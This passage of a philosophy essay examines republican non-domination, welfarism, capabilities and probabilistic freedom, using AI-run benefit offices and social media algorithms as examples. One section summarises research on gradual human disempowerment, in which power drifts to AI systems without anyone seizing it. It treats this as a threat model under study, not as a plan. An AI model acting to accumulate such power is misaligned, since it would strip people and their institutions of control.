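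Hamilton has a better case against social media companies, whose executives know they can change what users see. Research done with Facebook's help found that people posted more positive or negative messages depending on what appeared in their feeds. Hamilton also cites reporting that Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, rejected proposals to limit inflammatory posts because they might hurt the business. Some newer studies have eased fears that these platforms radicalise people. Hamilton replies that the companies have this power whether or not it has radicalised people.

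Only some uses of this power would be interference in Pettit's sense. If a company hid all news of a protest from people who would have gone, it would come close to removing an option. Showing them more cheerful posts probably wouldn't remove or misrepresent any option. An evaluator would have to ask which choices the company could affect by changing the feed, and how.

Hamilton thinks the option to leave would protect users very little. Companies also collect data through email and online storage, which many people need for work, and someone who deletes every account still lives under politicians whom other users elected. Hamilton gives companies some credit for tools such as a "Not Interested" button or a setting that stops apps from tracking people. These tools give users some control, but if the company can withdraw them whenever it likes, users have that control only by its permission.

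At the political level, a company and a state may hold power over the same people. Before an important election, X complied with demands from Turkey's leaders to censor some content. Turkish users were subject both to their own government and to a foreign company that could have refused. Hamilton also discusses American fears that China could use TikTok to influence public opinion. Hamilton argues that forcing a sale of the app allows American legislators to regulate its algorithm. That may give American voters more control, but it gives none to users in other countries.

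Hamilton regards this argument as compatible with Sparks and Jayaram's, and it largely is. Sparks and Jayaram describe software that takes over a decision from an official, while Hamilton describes software that extends a power newspapers and broadcasters already had. Whether automation reduces domination depends partly on who could have made the decision before and who can change the software now.

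### When no one takes the power

In all these cases, an identifiable someone holds the power. By contrast, *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a future in which people lose their influence without any AI or human setting out to take it.

They argue that economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well partly because they need people. Voting and consumer choice help, and so does the need of companies for workers and of governments for taxpayers and soldiers. In the United States, about 60% of GDP pays for labour. If AI could do the work better and more cheaply, firms that kept their human staff would lose out to firms that replaced them. A state that lived on taxes from AI profits would have less reason to listen to its citizens. The companies that profited could use their wealth to influence politics and public opinion, making the process harder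 to stop.

People might not notice that this was happening. Kulveit and colleagues describe relative disempowerment, in which people stay rich, perhaps through public payments or shares in companies, while their part in economic decisions shrinks. In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to meet even basic needs. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) adds that surviving humans would be permanently disempowered only if they had lost both their influence and every realistic means of regaining it, so delegating tasks to AI would not be enough.

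An evaluator who follows Pettit would find many cases of domination as AI replaces human workers. If a government no longer needs its citizens' work or taxes, they lose one of their checks on it. Employees likewise lose a check on their employer if they can no longer threaten to strike. In both cases, an existing agent's power over people becomes less constrained.

An agent-based account of domination has difficulty with the process as a whole. A chief executive who insisted on keeping human staff would lose business to competitors, and a minister who restrained those competitors might see the industry move abroad. If no one can stop the process and no one has it as a goal, no agent has power over it, and a market is not an agent on Pettit's definition. People may have lost control of their future, but on that account, the process itself doesn't count as dominating them, any more than a drought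 does.

Theorists of structural domination answer that a market, unlike a drought, is something people made and could have made differently. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces their view to nineteenth-century labour republicans. A worker with no land or tools has to find an employer. Before the worker finds one, no particular boss has power over them, but they are already unable to refuse having a boss. This lack of freedom is hard to explain by pointing to any one agent.

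Theorists disagree about how far to take this idea. Rafeeq Hasan argues in *Republicanism and Structural Domination* (2021) that institutions themselves dominate, as the institution of slavery dominates the slave and labour law dominates the worker. Gädeke distinguishes interpersonal domination, by a particular person whom social structures empower, from systemic domination, which people suffer even when no such person is present. Vrousalis keeps the dominator and the dominated but adds a "regulator", the roles and norms that uphold their relation. On this view, capitalists can dominate workers without sharing an intention or acting together. In Justice Everywhere's *The Capitalist Cage*, Vrousalis compares this to Jean Renoir's anti-war film, in which decent people on both sides end up enslaving one another.

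These theories would lead to different conclusions about gradual disempowerment. If the owners of AI companies kept their influence while everyone else lost theirs, Vrousalis could call the owners dominators even if they never coordinated. Abizadeh (2025) lends this some support by arguing, in *Elicitory Structural Power and Agential Power*, that agents can have structural power that doesn't work through their intentional actions. The political theorist Brian Barry had objected that getting what you want without doing anything is no evidence of power.

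But Kulveit and colleagues also consider a future in which power effectively passes to AI systems. If the owners lost control too, and the systems were not agents, there would be no dominator on Vrousalis's account. Hasan's account would still apply, because it allows for an institution to dominate by itself.

Pettit and Lovett would reply that structures make domination possible but that only agents dominate. This view is useful in practice because it helps an evaluator identify whose power needs a check. But an evaluator who looks only at existing power-holders could examine every company and government in turn and miss a loss of influence that they all share. It would be safer to record such a loss separately, without deciding whether to call it domination.

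### Two mistakes about automation

An evaluator can mistakenly attribute an owner's power to the tool the owner uses. A writer in Boston Review (2024) warns that treating machine learning tools as a unique threat to democracy may obscure the real dangers. Suppose the warehouse firm responds to complaints by replacing its scheduling program with human supervisors, who must follow the same targets and whom the firm can overrule at any time. An evaluator who thought the software held the power would record an improvement. But the workers would be as much in the firm's power as before, and they would also be subject to the supervisors' moods.

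Automation can also reduce domination by taking some discretion away from officials. Imagine a housing office where caseworkers decide which family gets the next flat, so applicants bring them small gifts and avoid complaining. The elected council then introduces a program that ranks families by published criteria. Neither the caseworkers nor the program's developer can alter the ranking, and families can appeal to a tribunal with the power to reverse it. Waiting times may be no shorter and the same families may get the flats, but caseworkers can no longer move a family down the list for being rude.

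## What information a welfare score contains

An evaluator could not have known from the housing office's figures alone that its caseworkers had lost their power over applicants. The economist and philosopher Amartya Sen based a general objection to welfarism on this kind of missing information.

Utilitarians are welfarists because they add up everyone's welfare and look at nothing else. Someone who gives extra weight to the worst off can be a welfarist too. Both need to know only how well each person is doing.

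In *A Liberal Theory of Social Welfare*, Chang (2000) retells a case that Sen used to show what a welfare score leaves out. A society has two members, one richer than the other. Under one policy, the government taxes the richer person and gives the money to the poorer one. Under another, it lets the poorer person, who is a sadist, torture the richer one. Under either policy, the poorer person's welfare rises from 4 to 7 and the richer person's falls from 8 to 6. Total welfare rises from 12 to 13 both times, and a welfarist has to rank the two policies equally. Anyone who prefers the tax is relying on some fact other than the two people's welfare.

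The utilitarian philosopher R. M. Hare thought such cases too fantastic to test a moral theory, since real sadists are very unlikely to gain enough pleasure to outweigh their victims' suffering. This objection has some force against the torturer example but much less against examples of domination, because it is realistic for an official to have a power and never use it.

Sen's point is easy to state formally. Write u₁, u₂, …, uₙ for the welfare of each of the n people in a state of affairs. A welfarist's score, W, is some function of these numbers and of nothing else:

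W = F(u₁, u₂, …, uₙ)

If every person has the same welfare in two states, F gives both states the same W, whether it adds the welfare numbers, averages them or takes the lowest. The inputs to F don't include who holds power over whom, so a difference in power can affect W only by changing someone's welfare.

### Two benefit offices

Two benefit offices have each used the same AI system to decide 1,000 claims. In Office A, the director may override any decision at will, and no one can reverse the override. In Office B, the director may override a decision only on a ground the office has already published, and the claimant can then appeal to a panel that can restore the original decision. Neither director has ever overridden a decision.

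| | Office A | Office B |
|---|---|---|
| Claims approved | 900 of 1,000 | 900 of 1,000 |
| Average satisfaction with the service (out of 10) | 8.1 | 8.1 |
| Average life satisfaction (out of 10) | 7.0 | 7.0 |
| Overrides so far | 0 | 0 |
| Director needs a published ground | No | Yes |
| Panel can reverse the director | No | Yes |

Claimants do not know about the difference because Office B would explain the right of appeal only in a letter announcing an override, and it has never sent one. The appeal is still a real check, since any claimant who needed it would hear of it in time.

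Many of the claimants pay their rent out of the benefit, so Office A's director could take away their option of staying in their homes, and therefore dominates them. Office B's director has far less of this power, although Pettit would also want the claimants, as citizens, to share control over which grounds the office publishes.

The comparison is exact if each claimant in Office A can be paired with one in Office B who has the same circumstances, waited the same time for the same decision and gave the same survey answers. An auditor would then find the same approval and error rates in both offices for every group of claimants. The offices would also have the same lowest life satisfaction score and the same gap between the highest and lowest scores. A bigger sample or a more sophisticated statistic wouldn't help an evaluator tell the offices apart, because the two records of what happened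 would still be identical.

This tie needs several assumptions. Equal averages alone would not guarantee it. If everyone in Office A reported a life satisfaction of 7, while half of Office B's claimants reported 4 and the other half 10, both averages would be 7, but an evaluator who cared most about the worst off would prefer Office A. Pairing the claimants rules out that preference, as long as the evaluator doesn't mind who is at which level.

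The tie is also limited to realised welfare, so an evaluator who estimated the chance of future overrides might score the offices differently. If claimants in Office A knew about the director's power, they might worry and report lower welfare. The tie also requires that Office B's appeals panel cost nothing, since otherwise someone would have to pay for it.

The remaining assumption is about what welfare is. Chang notes that economists generally define a person's utility as the satisfaction of their preferences. A preference can go unsatisfied without the person finding out. For example, someone who wants a faithful spouse does not get what they want if the spouse is secretly having an affair. Likewise, a claimant who wants not to be at an official's mercy is worse off in Office A, whatever they report in the survey. A welfarist who accepts this theory can rank Office B higher without giving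 up welfarism.

That defends the doctrine, but it does little to improve the measures, because the survey results would still be 8.1 and 7.0. The evaluator would have to find out about the preference separately, perhaps by describing both offices to claimants and asking which they would choose. Even then, domination would count only to the extent that claimants minded it. A claimant who had come to like being looked after would add nothing to the case for Office B, even though Office A's director would have just as much power over that claimant as over the others.

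### Counting what people are able to do

Sen's remedy was to collect different information. In his capability approach, an evaluator looks at people's *functionings*, the things they manage to do or be, such as eating well or following public life, and at their *capabilities*, the functionings they could achieve. Silva-Leander (2011), in *On the Possibility of Measuring Freedom*, recalls Sen's contrast between a starving man and a fasting man, who both go without food although the fasting man could eat.

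A measure of capabilities therefore includes options that people don't take. It less obviously includes powers that *other* people don't use. In *The Idea of Justice*, Sen (2009) considers this issue using three versions of the life of a disabled woman who cannot leave her house without help. In the first, no one helps her. In the second, volunteers or helpers from the local social security system always take her out when she wants to go. In the third, she has well-paid servants who must obey her.

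Her capabilities are much the same in the second and third versions, because in both she can go out whenever she likes. A republican would say that she is free only in the third. Sen accepts that this difference is real and that the republican approach has a "discriminating power that the capability approach lacks".

Sen still refuses to replace capability with republican freedom. A woman stuck at home is in a very different position from one who goes out every day with volunteers, and an evaluator who recorded both simply as unfree would miss what the volunteers had achieved. Sen makes a similar point about Akbar, the sixteenth-century Mughal emperor, who decreed that no one should suffer interference on account of religion. Most of his subjects had faced discrimination because they were not Muslims, and the decree gave them a freedom worth having, although they could not have stopped Akbar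 if he had decided otherwise. Sen concludes that freedom has several aspects and that evaluators need more than one idea of it.

His second case combines two arrangements that a republican would want to separate. Volunteers could stop coming whenever they liked. But if the woman has an enforceable legal right to a helper, she depends on the social security system but not on anyone's favour, and her position is closer to that of the woman with servants.

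Pettit (2001), in *Capability and Freedom*, argues that capability, properly understood, already excludes dependence on other people's favour. Sen had agreed that people who can get only one of two options are not free to choose between them just because they want the one they can get. Otherwise a prisoner could become free by learning to prefer prison. Pettit extends this reasoning to argue that freedom cannot depend on the goodwill of the powerful, since a slave could then become free by learning to please the owner.

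Pettit's example is an oil-rich ruler who decides, perhaps on a whim, to spend an enormous income on the country's poor. They get plentiful food, excellent teachers, subsidised helicopters and treatment in the best foreign hospitals. Pettit says that these people have good *prospects* of functioning well but lack the *capability*, because nothing binds the ruler to keep spending, however likely that is.

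If capability means this, a capability measure would distinguish between the two benefit offices. But to apply it, the evaluator would have to read the rules on overrides to find out whether anyone could withdraw the benefit at will, because a survey of how the claimants were living would not show this.

In *Some Reflections on Capability and Republican Freedom*, Qizilbash suggests keeping Sen's idea of capability and adding self-respect to the things people should be able to achieve. If the disabled woman cannot respect herself while she relies on volunteers, she lacks something in the second case that she has in the third. This difference depends on her knowing who is helping her and why. Office A's claimants have never heard of the override, so it gives them no reason to think less of themselves. Qizilbash also points to the philosopher Martha Nussbaum's list of central capabilities, which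 includes having the "social bases of self-respect". If those bases include a person's legal position, Office A's claimants lack one, but the evaluator again has to look at the rules to find this out.

Measuring capabilities has been difficult even in Sen's less demanding sense. Silva-Leander wrote in 2011, more than thirty years after Sen proposed the approach, that no one had yet measured a capability set. The best-known indices inspired by Sen's approach, such as the United Nations' Human Development Index, recorded what people had achieved. Researchers cannot directly observe the options that people turn down, so they have to infer them from people's resources and choices, using assumptions about how people behave. An evaluator who recorded only achievements would have the same data on which the two offices tie.

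### A capability account of AI

London and Heidari (2023), in *Beneficent Intelligence*, use the capability approach to define when an AI system benefits someone. They represent a person's freedom as the set of all combinations of functionings the person could achieve, given their resources, personal characteristics and the society they live in. They define an interaction as anything another agent or an AI system does that changes one of these three.

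They set two conditions that every permissible interaction must meet:

1. It must leave the person at least one way of living that reaches a minimum level of every basic capability, such as health or control over one's environment.
2. For each of the best lives that were open to the person before, judged by their own considered values, it must leave open one that is at least as good.

These conditions can reveal problems that a wellbeing score would miss. London and Heidari describe someone who buys a monitoring system for an older relative out of concern for the relative's safety. The system may well make the relative safer. But if the relative values privacy more than safety, it may keep them from living the life they most want, in which case it fails the second condition.

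Their list of failures includes domination, alongside unjustified paternalism, coercion, deception and exploitation. A dominating agent has enough power over someone's information or circumstances that the person chooses whatever the agent wants them to, regardless of their own values. One of their examples is an agent who controls what a social media platform displays and uses this to influence users' political views.

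Like Pettit's definition, this one begins with a power. But London and Heidari then explain that domination is wrong because the agent uses that power to shape the other person's conduct for the agent's own ends. Office A's director has not shaped anyone's conduct, and the unused override has not changed any claimant's resources, characteristics or range of possible lives. Office A therefore passes both conditions as easily as Office B does.

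Under the model, an evaluator could avoid this result by giving Office A's claimants a lower rating for control over their environment, but doesn't have to. London and Heidari also warn that people become vulnerable to domination as they come to depend on AI systems, whereas a republican would say that people are already dominated if they depend on a system that someone else can change at will.

*Republican Freedom and the Rule of Law* (List, 2005) describes an input that does separate the two offices, a person's "rights set". A person's "capability set" contains the options open to them in the world as it is. The rights set is smaller, containing only the options that would remain open in all relevant possible worlds, for instance all those where the laws and institutions are the same but the people in power have different wishes.

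List compares two countries. The first has an absolute ruler who happens to give the citizens a wide range of resources and choices. The second is a poorer republic that can offer only a few, but the constitution entitles citizens to them and the rule of law protects that entitlement. People in the first country have large capability sets but empty rights sets, while people in the second have smaller capability sets whose contents are all in their rights sets too.

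In Office A, an approved benefit belongs to the claimant's capability set but not to the rights set, because the claimant could lose it if the director took a dislike to them. In Office B, it belongs to both sets if the appeals panel does its job. To fill in the rights set, an evaluator has to find out what each director *could* do under the office's rules, which the welfare data don't show.

### The price of a domination term

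An evaluator who has this extra information might want to include it in the score. One simple method is to subtract half a point from average life satisfaction if anyone can override decisions at will. Office B then scores 7.0 and Office A 6.5, which looks like an improvement over using average satisfaction alone.

The legal economists Kaplow and Shavell showed in *Any Non-welfarist Method of Policy Assessment Violates the Pareto Principle* (2001) that a score that takes account of anything besides welfare will sometimes violate the Pareto principle. According to this principle, if everyone prefers one state of affairs to another, then it is better. Such a score will sometimes rank one state above another even though everyone would be better off in the second.

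This happens with the two offices if the appeals panel costs £200,000 a year to run. Office A has no panel, so it divides that money among its 1,000 claimants, and the extra £200 raises each claimant's life satisfaction by 0.1. Office A's average rises to 7.1, and the penalty reduces its score to 6.6. The evaluator still ranks Office B higher, although every claimant in Office A is better off than the matching claimant in Office B.

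A smaller penalty would only reduce the size of the payment needed to produce the conflict. With a penalty of 0.05, a payment that raised everyone's satisfaction by 0.01 would do it. The general argument has the same shape:

1. If a score depends on something besides welfare, there are two states in which everyone is equally well off but the scores differ.
2. Take the state with the lower score and give everyone in it a little more of something they all want, such as money.
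3. Everyone there is now better off than in the other state.
4. If small changes in the amount of money make only small changes to the score, a small enough gift will not close the gap, so the score still favours the state in which everyone is worse off.

The condition in the fourth step is called continuity. Kaplow and Shavell (2004) state it explicitly in a reply published under the same title, and require it for only one good.

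They conclude that people should judge policies by welfare alone. They say that following a principle of fairness must sometimes make everyone worse off, including the people the principle was meant to help. This is awkward for a republican, who added the penalty to protect the claimants.

Part of the difficulty disappears if welfare means the satisfaction of preferences. Claimants who understood the director's power might turn down £200 to keep the right of appeal. If they would, they are not better off in Office A, and the score matches their preferences. The conflict remains for claimants who know about the power but would still rather have the money.

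Chang argues that evaluators can care about fairness without violating the Pareto principle, because a theory with several principles can give Pareto priority. Whenever everyone prefers the same option, the evaluator chooses it. Considerations such as domination count only when people disagree or are indifferent. Under this rule, the evaluator chooses Office A if every claimant would rather have the £200. If even one claimant prefers to keep the panel, the Pareto principle does not rank the two offices, and the evaluator can choose Office B because the director's power in Office A is unchecked.

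The proof does not apply to this rule because the rule is not continuous. With no payment, Office B is better, but if Office A pays each claimant one penny and they all prefer the penny, Office A becomes better. Chang accepts such jumps and thinks continuity is too restrictive, because it excludes plausible theories on which people have rights that they may give up. Chang also shows that such a rule can be followed consistently, by constructing two scoring functions that respect both fairness and the Pareto principle and rank all the alternatives without cycles.

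A republican may not want people to be able to sell their protection for so little money. After describing the oil-rich ruler, Pettit suggests that in normal circumstances people should perhaps never give up capabilities, in his sense, for better prospects. Someone who took that view would keep the appeals panel however much money the claimants were offered, unless the claimants would be destitute without the money. Anyone who takes this view has to accept that the Pareto principle is sometimes wrong, as Sen does for different reasons.

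In *Pareto versus Welfare* (2008), the legal scholar Robert Hockett disputes Kaplow and Shavell's conclusion on different grounds. He argues that no one can construct a welfare score from preferences alone, because someone first has to decide whose preferences count and how to combine them. For example, most welfare economists leave out animals, and Hockett doubts that the only reason is that animals haven't asked to be included. Similarly, an evaluator of the benefit offices has to decide whether to include claimants' children, or people who were too discouraged to apply, and can't settle this using the life satisfaction data.

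If Hockett is right, even the simplest welfare score depends on judgements that are not about welfare levels. Including domination would then add one more such judgement. But the argument doesn't show that domination should be included, or how much weight it should have.

Kaplow and Shavell's theorem applies to a score that ranks states of affairs. An evaluator can instead report separately that Office A's claimants average 7.1 and that its director can override any decision at will. The conflict returns when someone has to decide whether the panel is worth £200,000.

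### Guaranteed freedom and unanimous wishes

List's theorem shows that the Pareto principle conflicts with republican freedom. It builds on Sen's *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal* (1970), which starts from the idea that some matters should be entirely up to the individual. For instance, a person should be able to sleep on their back or their belly, even if most of their neighbours have a preference about it.

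Sen's best-known case concerns a book that some people disapprove of. In a simplified version, Ann and Ben have one copy of a novel that Ann considers indecent. Ann would most like nobody to read it, but she would rather read it herself than let it corrupt Ben. Ben wants to read it, but he would enjoy the thought of Ann reading it even more. Their rankings are:

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
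|---|---|---|---|
| **Ann** | Nobody reads it | Ann reads it | Ben reads it |
| **Ben** | Ann reads it | Ben reads it | Nobody reads it |

If Ann and Ben each decide about their own reading, "nobody" is better than "Ann" because Ann prefers it, and "Ben" is better than "nobody" because Ben prefers it. But both prefer "Ann" to "Ben", so the Pareto principle makes "Ann" better than "Ben". Every outcome is therefore worse than one of the others. If Ann and Ben exercise their rights, Ben reads the book, although both would have preferred Ann to read it.

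Someone who understands freedom as non-interference can reply that few people are like Ann and Ben. If the actual members of a society mind their own business, they can all have this freedom without it conflicting with their unanimous wishes. A republican can't give this reply, because a freedom that lasts only while others happen to be tolerant is much like the freedom of the kindly master's slave.

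List therefore requires that a person's choice prevail whatever anyone else might come to want. By the theorem, if people could have any combination of preferences, no constitution can both guarantee this to even two people, over one pair of options each, and ensure that society always follows unanimous preferences. List had already argued in an earlier article, *The impossibility of a Paretian republican?* (2004), that republicans cannot easily avoid this result by assuming that the combinations of preferences that cause the conflict never arise.

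Republicans can also drop the Pareto principle, which guarantees that society will always follow unanimous preferences. List thinks this is acceptable if the principle is only about economic efficiency. It is harder to accept if the principle expresses respect for what everyone openly wants, since republicans believe that citizens should control their government. Republicans could also try to design institutions that make people tolerant, or at least make meddling unlikely, but they ask for a stronger guarantee than a low probability of meddling.

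Chang's proposal that people may give up their rights suggests a simpler solution, a deal in which Ann agrees to read the book and Ben agrees not to. Both prefer this outcome to Ben reading it, and neither is subject to the other's will, just as Andrea was not subject to Bob's when she gave him the key to her alcohol cupboard. However, the deal has to bind Ann after she makes it. Her wish not to read the book would then no longer prevail, so she would not have the unconditional guarantee that the theorem requires.

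Republicans probably don't need a guarantee that strong. List sets aside which interference is arbitrary, so in the formal model Ann loses freedom whenever her choice doesn't prevail, even if the reason is an agreement she made or a law that she and Ben control equally. Republicans think such restrictions are compatible with freedom. But they do want to protect a few private choices against everyone else's wishes, and the theorem requires only one such choice for each of two people.

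List also warns that, in practice, protecting options more securely may leave people with fewer of them. Generous citizens might give the poor more through charity than a welfare state would, particularly if taxes and public provision discouraged giving. The poor would then have larger capability sets but smaller rights sets under the charitable system than under the welfare state. Office A's claimants are in a similar position once they receive the extra £200, because they have more to spend than Office B's claimants but keep their benefit only as long as the director leaves it alone.

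## Whether counting risk solves the problem

The two benefit offices tied because the evaluator looked only at how claimants had fared so far. A defender of welfare-based evaluation can reply that unchecked power is bad because its holder may abuse it, and that a competent evaluator already allows for harm that hasn't happened yet. On this view, the evaluator should compare the offices by expected welfare, weighting the welfare in each possible future by that future's probability.

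Suppose that each year a director has a chance p of turning hostile and overriding 100 approved claims, and that each override takes 10 units of welfare from the claimant. In Office A, no one can reverse an override, so the claimants lose 1,000 units if this happens. Office B's director is just as likely to turn hostile, but appeals restore 90% of the loss, so its claimants lose only 100. The expected yearly loss is therefore 1,000p in Office A and 100p in Office B.

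| Yearly chance of a hostile director (p) | Expected loss in Office A | Expected loss in Office B | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 100 | 10 | 90 |
| 1 in 100 | 10 | 1 | 9 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Zero | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If the offices are otherwise the same, Office A ranks below Office B whenever p is above zero, even without a separate penalty for domination. But the difference is 900p, so it shrinks with p and disappears if the director is perfectly benevolent, even though Office A's director has the same power in the top and bottom rows of the table.

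The size of the difference matters once the appeals panel costs money. Suppose sharing the panel's budget among the claimants would raise their welfare by 9 units a year. An evaluator who went by expected welfare would keep the panel if p were above 1 in 100. If p were lower, the evaluator would close the panel, and the claimants would lose their protection because their director seemed kind.

One answer is that p is never really zero. Carter and Shnayderman (2018), in *The Impossibility of "Freedom as Independence"*, describe as "mind-bogglingly unrealistic" a scenario in which a kindly master's slave is virtually as free as anyone else. The master would have to be extremely unlikely to interfere, whatever the slave did, and extremely unlikely to sell the slave or to die without arranging for the slave's release, and yet for some reason not free the slave now.

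Office A's director will also retire one day, so p has to account for successors. Small risks also add up over the years. If p is 1 in 100 each year and the years are independent, the chance of at least one hostile year in thirty is about 26%.

### Freedom as a matter of probability

Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer, who devised the example of the gentle giant, make a similar argument about freedom itself. They defend a "pure negative" view of freedom, that one person makes another unfree to do something only by preventing them from doing it. On this view, a person's overall freedom depends on how many combinations of actions are open to them, and on how likely other people would be to stop them if they tried. Robert Goodin and Frank Jackson also treat probability as central to freedom in *Freedom from Fear* (2007).

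Kramer replies to Pettit's worry that a slave could become free by pleasing the owner. In Kramer's example, which Moen (2023) retells in *Republican Freedom and Liberal Neutrality*, a bully called Barry won't let Ernest eat an apple until Ernest has spent some time currying favour. Ernest was free from the start to eat the apple after grovelling, so the flattery gives him no new freedom. Barry has taken away every combination of actions in which Ernest eats the apple *without* grovelling.

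This argument supports freedom as non-interference better than it supports welfare-based evaluation. Carter and Kramer consider how likely interference would be *if* the person tried to do something, whereas expected welfare depends on how likely interference actually is. Suppose Office A's director would stop the benefit of anyone who criticised the office in a newspaper, but no claimant ever wants to. The chance of interference is then zero, and so is the expected loss of welfare. On Carter and Kramer's account the claimants are still less free, because they can't both criticise the office and keep their benefit. To discover this, an evaluator would need to know how the director would respond to criticism that no claimant is going to make.

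Pettit wants interference to be outside the power-holder's reach, not just unlikely, so he doesn't think a better estimate of its probability would solve the problem. He gives probability a role only where no agent yet has the power to interfere. Goldwater notes that Carter and Kramer concede that, on their account, the slave's exposure to interference is contingent and a matter of likelihood. For Pettit, such contingent exposure cannot explain why slavery makes people unfree.

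Pettit's standard also has a problem, because it is never impossible for someone to stab a passer-by. Republicans reply that it need only be impossible *with impunity*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Positive and Negative Liberty* (2003, revised June 2026) asks whether a 70% prosecution rate would be enough to remove impunity. Even if the police caught every attacker, some people would still get stabbed, and it would be odd to say that their freedom was unaffected.

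Sean Ingham and Frank Lovett offered another reply in 2019. They think a power-holder's possible hostility can be ignored if nobody would behave very differently after learning that this person was not hostile. In a traditional patriarchal society, news that a particular husband was benevolent would matter, since employers might start offering his wife jobs. They therefore count her as dominated, but they count a wife in San Francisco as free, because people there already expect husbands not to interfere and the same news would change nothing.

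Critics say that Ingham and Lovett's test amounts to a probability threshold, since people ignore a danger when it is unlikely enough. They also describe a husband who could stop his wife from leaving the house. She is terminally ill and deeply depressed, and everyone knows she doesn't want to go out, so news of his good intentions wouldn't change what she does, yet he still has the power to stop her. Office A raises a similar doubt, because its claimants have never heard of the override. Telling them that the director was kind might not change what they did, and the director could then pass the test. According to the encyclopedia, it is unsettled whether republican freedom is really distinct from negative freedom.

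### Scope and robustness

Building on work by List and Pettit, Moen compares definitions of freedom along two dimensions. A definition's *scope* is the range of interference it counts as making people unfree. Its *robustness* is how far it requires protection from that interference even if other people's preferences changed. Pure negative freedom has the widest possible scope, because every act of prevention counts, but minimal robustness, because only actual prevention takes a particular freedom away. Republican freedom has a narrower scope, because it excludes interference controlled by the people subject to it, and demands more robustness.

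No definition of freedom can maximize both scope and robustness, because protecting people involves interfering with someone. A landowner's electric fence secures the estate by keeping other people off it. Anyone who says freedom requires such protection must stop counting the fence as a source of unfreedom, which reduces the scope. Maximum robustness is unachievable even with a very narrow scope, because no fence or police force works regardless of what everyone else might want.

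In the paper on neutrality, Moen argues that the two sides mostly want the same institutions in practice, even though they define freedom so differently. Reliably enforced rights make interference less likely, so people can count on more combinations of actions. These rights also let people look one another in the eye without fear. As Bentham saw, coercive law can protect more liberty than it takes away.

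The two views differ if republicans ask for more protection than Pettit does. Pettit is content for citizens to go about their lives as long as they are ready to protest when something goes wrong. A stricter republican might expect them to search for abuses and check that their neighbours do the same. Moen thinks this would take away more of people's options than it added. The state would also have to encourage everyone to value political vigilance, so it could no longer be neutral between different ideas of a good life.

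If Moen is right, both sides would usually favour a panel like Office B's. But Moen's argument compares two ideas of freedom, so an evaluator of expected welfare might still close the panel. Claimants who never used the extra security would gain no welfare from it, and the evaluator could give them the panel's budget instead.

### A position in between

In *Freedom as independence*, List and Valentini (2016) define a person as free to do something when relevant constraints on doing it are robustly absent (as explained in Philosophical Disquisitions' *Understanding Freedom as Independence*, 2016). They agree with Pettit's republican view that a master's kindness is not enough to make someone free. Unlike Pettit, they count a constraint as a loss of freedom even when it is not arbitrary, so a fair law that citizens control still makes people less free, though it may be justified.

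This would spare an evaluator from deciding whether citizens had a fair share of control over a law. But Carter and Shnayderman argue that if possible constraints make people unfree even when they are very improbable, nobody is free to do anything. They imagine Mark falling asleep beside his wife, who could easily stab him with a kitchen knife. She has no wish to, but only her own decision prevents it. List and Valentini limit the relevant possibilities to "nearby" worlds, those much like our own. This limit doesn't exclude the stabbing, because a world in which Mark's wife picks up the knife is very similar to ours, however unlikely it is. Mark therefore seems to be as unfree as the slave of a kindly master. He is also no freer than someone whose spouse is about to stab them, since neither has any freedom.

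List and Valentini could reply that the law permits the master to interfere but forbids Mark's wife to stab him. Carter and Shnayderman answer that the law also permits a lot of interference, such as a neighbour mowing the lawn while Mark is trying to nap. Republicans can dismiss the knife example more easily, because Mark's wife could not stab him with impunity.

A second objection matters more for evaluation. List and Valentini used the US Patriot Act, which gave the government broad security powers, to support their view. Carter and Shnayderman compare its effects on Joe, a white Christian who works for an insurance company in rural South Dakota, and Musa, a devout Muslim from Pakistan who is studying nuclear physics in the United States. The government is much more likely to use the powers against Musa, but on List and Valentini's definition the Act affects both men's freedom equally.

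Probability adds information here. If Office A's director disliked immigrants, a report describing only the director's unchecked power over all claimants would omit who was in most danger. So would an expected loss for the whole office, unless the evaluator estimated p separately for immigrants and everyone else.

### Distant threats

Gerald Gaus pushed the objection further with the example of a former Soviet general who maintains a battery of working nuclear missiles as a hobby. The general has no intention of launching them, and almost nobody knows they exist. Gaus accepted that people were less secure than they thought, but found it absurd to say that they were less free, or that they became freer when the general gave up the missiles.

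Bryan (2021), in *Freedom as non-domination, robustness, and distant threats*, accepts the conclusion that Gaus found absurd: people within range of the missiles are dominated because the general can launch at will. But Bryan counts a threat as domination only if it comes from intentional action, endangers a person's standing as a free citizen, and is possible without a drastic change in human nature or society.

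Bryan suggests using such cases to test institutions. If one man can keep nuclear missiles as a hobby, the authorities have failed to track old weapons or to enforce the law, and fixing those failures would also protect people from other threats. Bryan applies the same test to OPEC, the group of oil producers, which could raise prices sharply without having to consider the people affected. Paul Sagar finds it implausible that this possibility makes everyone unfree, but Bryan thinks it shows the need for global regulation. Bryan admits that entrenching so many protections would leave citizens with less to decide democratically.

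This response is more useful to an evaluator than arguing about whether the general really makes people unfree. The general's p may be tiny, and an expected-loss figure might not show that nobody was monitoring the missiles.

### Why the risk from AI is hard to estimate

*Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation* (Lazar, 2022) assesses the power that AI gives to companies and governments. It uses a probabilistic idea of liberty, defined as protection from wrongful interference and from the risk of it. Republicans want to remove even the possibility of interference, but Lazar considers this goal impossible and undesirable. Lazar also thinks that non-domination combines concerns that explain more when kept apart: liberty, people's standing as one another's equals, and a community's ability to govern itself.

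This choice does not commit Lazar to judging AI by welfare. Even if p were close to zero, Lazar could object to Office A because its director stands above the claimants and answers to no one. Lazar holds that powerful people must use their power for good ends, but must also have a right to it and be subject to limits.

One of Lazar's examples is COMPAS, a program that informs decisions in American courts about whom to detain before trial. The chief executive of the company that owns it could affect decisions in dozens of jurisdictions by telling the engineers to adopt a different definition of fairness. Expected loss gives no extra weight to this concentration of power. If 100 offices like Office A each had their own director and a p of 1 in 100, their combined expected loss would be 1,000 units a year, usually from one or two bad offices at a time. If a single software company controlled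 the overrides in all 100 and had the same p, the expected loss would be the same, but in one year out of a hundred every office would turn hostile at once and claimants would lose 100,000 units.

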